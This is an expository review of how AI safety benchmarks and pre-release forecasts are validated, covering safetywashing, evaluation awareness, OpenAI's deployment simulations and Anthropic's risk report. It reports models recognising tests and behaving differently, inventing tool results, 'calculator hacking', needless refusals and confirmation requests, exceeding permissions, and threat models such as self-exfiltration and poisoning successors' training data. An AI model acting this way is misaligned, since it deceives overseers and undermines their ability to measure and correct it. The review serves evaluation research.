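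Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers: define the property being measured, measure only that property, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models saw the questions in training, use statistics, analyze the errors, and justify the claim to validity. Measuring only one property can be hard because, if a test requires answers in a particular computer format, a model can fail by getting the format wrong. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

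The review covers conference articles, so it leaves out tests that companies build and run privately, which supply many of the results in system cards. It also records only what authors wrote down. A benchmark can be valid even if nobody explained why, but its users then have to take its validity on trust.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Testing discriminant validity requires scores from many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 26 chat models to find out which benchmarks made it possible to present gains in capability as gains in safety. They called this practice "safetywashing".

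They first put each model's scores on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on a common scale. They then found the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model, called the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

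| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the passage | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, answer not in the passage | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

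For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. MT-Bench, which developers used to measure alignment, was therefore at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test.

BBQ asks questions about passages involving people from different social groups. Some questions are answerable from the passage, so a model needs to read carefully, and capable models do well. Capable models had no advantage on the unanswerable questions, where the correct response is that nobody can tell. BBQ presented the answerable questions as a comparison for the unanswerable ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and others still reported performance on the answerable questions as a safety result.

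They also found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, and resolution is better in a model that knows more answers. If a company presents a new model's better Brier score as better calibration, the improvement might really come from the model knowing more.

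In the ethics tests, knowledge rose with capability but good behavior did not. Ren and colleagues suggested this might be a general difference between tests of knowledge and tests of propensity, but warned against relying on it without measuring each benchmark. They also warned that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

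A high correlation between safety scores and capability is also ambiguous. Companies with large budgets may train models that are both more capable and more carefully aligned, in which case a good safety test would correlate with capability. Still, given the correlation, a rising score isn't enough to show that safety work caused the rise.

### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

The capability score in *Safetywashing* is a statistical summary, and it is not obvious what ability, if any, it corresponds to. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, took up this problem in a master's thesis at Oxford. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, started from the latent factor model that psychologists use for human abilities:

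x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, and f is the model's level on each of a few hidden abilities, or factors. L contains the weights for how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score that is specific to that test. Two mathematics tests have convergent validity if they both depend heavily on the same factor, and they also have discriminant validity if a history test depends on that factor much less.

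Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of task, such as logical deduction and detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. It rose with model size, measured by number of parameters, and Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size.

Kearns's alternative lets the hidden abilities depend on size and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It splits the dominant factor into three, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gives almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to be responsible for most of it, although Kearns attributes much of the improvement to including size.

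Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The factors did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tasks concerned safety.

The thesis still gives a reason to be careful with the word "capability" in the safetywashing results. Ren and colleagues separately correlated the safety benchmarks with the computing power used in training and got almost the same numbers, 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. Bigger training runs produced higher scores on these tests, but it is much less clear which ability was responsible.

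### Later audits of safety benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They confirmed that the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. That score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

They also found that benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked models quite differently, and that tests with the same format sometimes agreed more than tests of the same property. Weak agreement may mean that some benchmarks are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several properties that don't correlate with each other. The correlations between benchmarks don't show on their own which explanation is right.

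*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least some tests. Across 134 models, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in scores on eight safety benchmarks and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three was strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise several safety scores by making a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

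*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loophole in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, is right 53% of the time, and gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. In 1884, Gilbert pointed out the same problem in how Finley scored his tornado forecasts.

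The correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 but 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognized as safe. The second correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models. A claim that a benchmark "just measures capability" can therefore depend on which score and which models the researcher picked.

An unsafe model can also look worse than an incompetent one because it is more capable. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so its score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score among 18 models, but it recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Part of its apparent safety may come from failing at harmful tasks it attempted. Still, Wang and colleagues found some evidence that AgentHarm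 has convergent validity as a measure of harmful compliance, a narrower property than safety, because it agreed fairly well with a separate test of it (0.72).

The 2024 warning has held up for some benchmarks, especially BBQ, but not as a general rule about safety tests, because those tests vary in how they relate to capability, just as they vary in what they mean by safety.

### The same model on a different test

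Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a score as something that a model, a test and a procedure produce together. The prompt, the computing budget and the judge can all change the score while the model stays the same. A researcher can measure their effects by varying them and keeping the model fixed.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models each of 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers for four of the five sets of questions.

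| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the fifth set, facts about AI systems, the difference was one point and could easily be chance. The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted users' opinions most often in multiple choice, at 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often in the open-ended format, at 75%, compared with 42% in multiple choice.

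Some of the gap may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The sycophancy result also rests on only 70 questions, so it doesn't show that models are less sycophantic in conversation. But a developer could choose either procedure in good faith, and a reader who saw only one score wouldn't know how different the other was.

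In Gringras's main experiment, six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. A scaffold that let the model use simple tools and one that added a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

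Much of that drop seems to come from the test. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the model calls that handled the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, and four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Restoring the options also changed the prompts, so this doesn't fully isolate the cause.

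Individual models' scores changed more than the average did. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic had little effect overall, but on BBQ it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage contained no answer and cut it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained one. A company that published only the improvement on BBQ would appear to have reduced bias, even though its system had also become much more reluctant to state what the passage made clear.

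Gringras did not test for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals. Evaluations for scheming need the same check, but their results may not shift by the same amount.

### Whether suspicion of a test changes behavior

A model's belief that it is being tested can also vary while the model stays the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* measures this awareness by whether models mention a test unprompted and by how well they can tell tests from deployment when asked. A model could do both and still behave exactly as it would with a customer. To find out whether suspicion affects behavior, an experimenter has to change the model's suspicion and observe what it does.

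Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal activity in each of six open models on pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a signal of awareness. At each model's best layer, the signal distinguished ordinary conversations from MASK questions better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK contained no verbal sign of awareness, and the signal hardly predicted which responses contained one.

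The researchers then directly altered the internal activity of four models. Pushing it toward the "evaluator" side generally made the models write more about being tested, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows a causal effect on what models write about tests, but Heidari and colleagues did not test whether the intervention made the models lie less.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the measurement with a note on every prompt saying that the model's behavior was being evaluated. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. An evaluator who had run only the version with the note would have badly underestimated the bias.

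Models are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested, and a model might take such a note as a request to be careful. Without the note, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test. The experiment therefore shows that telling a model about a test can change its behavior, but a vague suspicion could have a much smaller effect.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment on gpt-oss-20b that strengthened internal features associated with either sycophancy or scheming. Both interventions raised evaluation awareness by about the same amount. When a model behaves differently in a test, a measure of awareness can't show whether it is hiding its intentions or giving researchers what it thinks they want.

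### Whether validity is a fourth kind of goodness

Murphy did not need a separate idea of validity because a rain forecast and a rain gauge both concern rain. An honesty score is much less directly related to whether a model is honest. Validity could be a fourth kind of goodness alongside consistency, quality and value, or a condition that a test must meet before its results can have quality.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes a chain in which traits influence behavior and behavior influences outcomes, with context affecting each step. A test may therefore measure a trait correctly without predicting any particular outcome. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates one such trait, a model's "latent safety ability", from its safe and unsafe answers. This estimate describes the model but does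 not predict what will happen at a company that uses it.

Suppose a test correctly finds that a model complies with 2% of harmful requests. At a company where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the model will comply with about 20 harmful requests per million requests. At a company where one in 100,000 is harmful, it will comply with about one per five million. The test is equally valid for both companies, but neither can use the 2% alone to forecast how many harmful requests the model will comply with.

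People who care about prediction can reply that a trait which predicts nothing can't be checked. If a "safety ability" didn't affect anything a model later did, nobody could show that the test measured it, or that it existed. Measurement theorists depend on predictions too. When they claim convergent validity, they predict how models will rank on another test, and Kearns judged the hidden factors partly by whether they could be used to predict a missing score. Even the 2% figure can be used to make a prediction when combined with the share of harmful requests.

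Wang and colleagues follow the view that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, which removes part of the disagreement. When a company uses a score to forecast incidents, failing to forecast them counts against the score's validity for that use. A researcher who uses the same score to compare two training methods may need it only to measure the trait.

Validity is not strictly necessary for quality, though. BBQ accuracy could predict complaints about bias quite well if more capable models also happened to be less biased, but the forecast would fail for a capable model that was very biased. Validity is therefore better understood as a reason to expect a test's predictions to hold when conditions change than as a fourth kind of goodness. However, a developer who reports that a model is less biased needs a valid test to support that claim, even if nobody uses the score to forecast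 anything.

An audit can't establish that a benchmark's predictions about deployment are right. A sycophancy test could cover every form of flattery, agree with other sycophancy tests, have no correlation with general knowledge and come with proper margins of error. It could still predict deployment badly if customers hold conversations of 100 messages and the test stops after one. All 56 benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared consist of single exchanges, so they could agree perfectly and all fail to detect a model that first gives in on the fortieth message.

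## Predictions checked against deployed models

Checking whether a test predicts how models behave in deployment requires records of that behavior, and developers hold most of them. OpenAI forecasts behavior by running a new model on past conversations. In June 2026, it published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which compares forecast and actual rates for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior in ChatGPT.

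### How the simulation works

The researchers choose user messages at random from people's conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add what it finds to their list. For each behavior on the list, they write instructions for a grader, another language model, and then keep those instructions fixed. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for harassment, the forecast is a rate of 20 per 100,000 after release. Once the model is released, the same grader reads a sample of its replies to real users, and the share it flags is the realized rate.

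Such a forecast can turn out to be wrong. For GPT-5.4, it covered the period from 7 to 21 days after release.

The simulation also covers long conversations, which single-exchange tests leave out. If the researchers happen to choose a user's fortieth message, the new model answers it with the earlier exchanges in its context. But the old model wrote those earlier replies, so the simulation may miss bad behavior that the new model would develop gradually in response to its own replies. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

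### What OpenAI predicted, and when

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the deployed models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the 20 behaviors were kinds of content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background.

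OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation would forecast better than assuming that every rate stays the same as with the previous model.
- It would forecast better than the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misbehavior would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more.

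The team filed its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but OpenAI had only the earlier ones when it decided to release the model.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One had weakened the forecasts based on challenging prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the tests of the first two hypotheses changed. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one if the simulation had no real advantage.

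| Version of the analysis | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Blind forecasts after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Blind forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers write that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The 0.006 doesn't count either, because it came from a mistake. They deserve credit for publishing corrections that weakened the case for their own method.

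### The simulation against a forecast of no change

The no-change forecast is that each behavior will be as common with GPT-5.4 as it was with GPT-5.2. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 behaviors.

| Behavior | No change | Simulation | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
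| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in the top four rows and further off in the bottom four. It was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviors overall, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that the simulation predicts better than the no-change forecast.

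The researchers used a form of the logarithmic score, which in this setting gives common behaviors much more influence than rare ones. The simulation's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancels its large loss on fabricated facts, and it would have had the better average without the row for fabricated facts. The result is closer to a draw than a defeat for the simulation because it depends so much on a few behaviors.

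Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and realized rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally. But some behaviors are more than 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

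The no-change forecast did well because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for three of the nine behaviors whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and for eight of the 11 that changed more. OpenAI argues that the behaviors that change most are the most important ones to forecast. That is reasonable, but sorting behaviors by how much they changed guarantees that the no-change forecast does badly in the second group, where it must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

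Still, a no-change forecast can't help anyone decide whether to hold back a new model, because it never predicts that the new model will be worse. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and a developer could have acted on that prediction.

### How often it got the direction right

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for challenging prompts. Only these 13 cases, over three releases, had both a realized rate that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a set of challenging prompts.

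A forum summary of the study presents the 92% as a result about GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in its list of key points that the simulation was right 92% of the time, without mentioning that this figure covers only rates that changed a lot. That condition matters because nobody knows before release which rates those will be. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the challenging prompts in 16 (59%). For GPT-5.4 alone, both methods were right in seven of nine cases.

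Eight of the 13 large changes were increases, so the simple rule of always predicting an increase would have been right 62% of the time, more often than the challenging prompts were. Three of the prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time.

The simulation clearly did better than the pessimist in this sample. But 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if we treat the cases as independent. When the researchers included behaviors without challenging prompts, the simulation's success rate for large changes was 84%.

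### Why some forecasts failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast was also for a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

A forecast like this can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers ran the simulation again with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Since this replay uses the right model and conversations, any gap between it and the realized rate comes from the environment. The gap between the replay and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations. Suppose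 the forecast rate was 10, the replay rate was 12 and the realized rate was 36. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This somewhat surprised the researchers, but it is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulated environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their system for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. That figure covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether forecasts of tool-related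 behaviors such as calculator hacking have improved.

Part of the difficulty is that realized rates change during a deployment, so a forecast that is right for the second and third weeks may be wrong by the tenth. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes between models exceeded that variation. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's standing instructions during these deployments, so the variation can't all be attributed to users.

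The simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting its rate. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have discovered it before that release. They found no other new kind of misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and nothing new with GPT-5.4, as their third hypothesis predicted. That conclusion assumes the audit never misses a new behavior that appears ten or more times in the sample. Calculator hacking is the only discovery that supports this assumption, and it was fairly common.

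### Reading a stress test as a forecast

The challenging prompts are a stress test, and their failure rates are very different from those in actual use. The table compares the two sets of rates for GPT-5.4.

| Behavior | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
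| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

A reader who took the 21% as a forecast would overestimate harassment in use by a factor of about 330. The factor is about 1,200 for graphic violence and 60 for sexual content, so no single correction would fix the whole column. The order is also misleading, because graphic violence looks worse than sexual content in the stress test, but sexual content was eight times as common in use.

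The last two rows mislead in the more dangerous direction. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but the grader flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in use, or 11,400 in every 100 million. So even a 0% on a stress test, such as the one OpenAI reported for Astra, doesn't mean the behavior never happens in use.

OpenAI warned against this reading in GPT-5.4's system card, and later in Astra's. To turn stress-test results into forecasts, the researchers plotted each behavior's stress-test rate against its realized rate for three earlier models and fitted a line on logarithmic scales. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the realized rate was 11.4. For harassment, the line was closer than the simulation. The simulation was closer on only six of the nine behaviors, so stress tests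 do provide some information about use, at least for someone who can compare them with past realized rates.

Most readers don't have past rates, and a stress test doesn't measure how often users write prompts like the ones in it. If GPT-5.4 had given harassing replies only to prompts as hard as those in the test, about 300 in every 100,000 user messages would have had to be that hard. That number could change quickly if the company launched a new product or attracted different users.

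GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% on the hacking test, which OpenAI designed after an incident at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise doesn't mean that Sol exceeds its permissions in half of the work people give it. OpenAI also tested Sol on agentic coding tasks and found that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but that "absolute rates remain low".

Stress tests are still useful. A car crash test shows what happens to the driver when a car hits a wall, not how often cars hit walls. A developer needs to know whether a model would help a terrorist, even if no terrorist appears in a sample of past conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it relies on stress tests for failures that are rare but severe. A stress test may also be a better predictor of failure rates for unusual users. Someone who spends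 all day trying to make a model misbehave will see failure rates closer to those in the left column of the table than the right.

### Tests that look like tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The report draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

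OpenAI's study measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use by showing it records of its own work and asking which kind each was. The model classed between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. It did the same for only 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues in the traditional tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations it wrongly classed as tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

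A model that can recognize a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. They found mentions of being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the type of test, but in only 0.018% of production conversations. They found reasoning about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of those test runs, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. On all three measures, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for production conversations.

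*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The problem may be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the newer model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar scores on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

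Using real conversations removes the obvious clues that a model is being tested, which may be the simulation's clearest advantage over traditional tests. But the figures come from GPT-5.2, and a more capable model might notice subtler signs, such as a tool that responds strangely.

### Simulating the work of agents

Tools are the hardest part to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and many depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session or that the agent itself changes. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to forecast.

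OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions of its employees using Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

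This shows that the sessions look realistic to GPT-5.4, but a realistic session can still produce a wrong forecast. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model and found rates of misbehavior close to those in the real sessions. They forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, but did not report the realized rates. The system card for GPT-6 Astra also includes forecasts of misaligned behavior from internal Codex sessions. The forecasts that OpenAI has checked against realized rates concern ChatGPT, where agents do much less of the work.

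### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have access to its private conversations, but they can replay public ones such as WildChat, a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. When OpenAI ran its simulation on 100,000 of these, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent conversations. 63.9% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better, somewhat above the 50% expected by chance.

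*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviors. The correlation between WildChat rates and realized rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the realized rate. If the predicted rate was 10 per 100,000, the realized rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to decide reliably whether a rate is above a fixed limit.

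For the six behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. The age and style of the conversations probably explain this. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the deception-related behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the reasoning was uncertain.

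Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misalignment. The two rankings of those 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

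The striking agreement between a sample of everyday chat and a stress test is evidence of convergent validity, not of successful prediction, because the comparison includes no realized rates. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the two may agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, which would make the score a weaker guide to the serious misbehavior Petri was built to find. They acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share this bias.

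### Who checks the forecasts

The realized rates in OpenAI's study measure how often GPT-5 flagged real replies. GPT-5 also graded the simulated replies, which means many of its mistakes affect both the forecast and the realized rate. If it missed half of all invented tool results, a forecast and a realized rate of 100 per 100,000 would match even though the true rate was 200.

False alarms matter just as much when a behavior is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would produce a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 for a behavior that never happens. Five of the 20 behaviors had realized rates below that with GPT-5.4. OpenAI had validated the graders for its earlier system cards, but it accepts that they may be imperfect. The graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they could miss deception that doesn't show up there. Having people grade a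 sample of both sets of replies, without knowing which set each reply came from, would better show how much the agreement depends on the grader.

The main study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A hospital or bank that runs an agent through the API can't assume that the forecasts apply to its agent.

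OpenAI also chose the behaviors, wrote the graders, ran the simulation and measured the outcomes. Registering the forecasts publicly makes it harder to revise them unnoticed, and the two corrections suggest that the researchers took the rules seriously. But nobody outside the company can recount the replies. Sheahan and Carroll's comparison isn't an independent check, because they also work at OpenAI and used its private data for the realized rates.

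OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the realized rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future system cards. Keeping the old measurement procedure running for one more release would probably have avoided the problem.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, are specific enough to check. OpenAI predicted about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies) and roughly 40% fewer disallowed responses about mental health (0.02%). It calculated these changes by comparing simulations of the two models, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. It also predicted that graders would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 replies for harassment. Checking that rate requires Sol's conversations with users, which only OpenAI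 can read.

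## Published risk reports and their outside reviews

OpenAI's forecasts for Sol name a behavior and a rate, so anyone with the right records can score them. Risk reports usually end with a phrase such as "the risk is low", which nobody can check against a count of replies. One can still ask whether the published conclusion matches what its writers privately think. That match is consistency in Murphy's sense, with the evaluator as the forecaster.

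Brooks and Doswell had only their forecasters' published numbers, but reviewers of risk reports sometimes have more information. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, has read unpublished versions of several of Anthropic's reports and interviewed the company's staff.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report's section on misalignment is about the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organization uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. For example, it might falsify the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data,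 copying itself to outside computers, and interfering with decisions in a major government.

Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed. The unknown kind could be pervasive, affecting a model's behavior almost everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. For each kind, Anthropic considers roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether the company would stop the harm in time.

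| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The overall risk is low if the factors in every row multiply to a small number. Anthropic also has to show that it hasn't overlooked an important danger, so it argues separately that its list of eight is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

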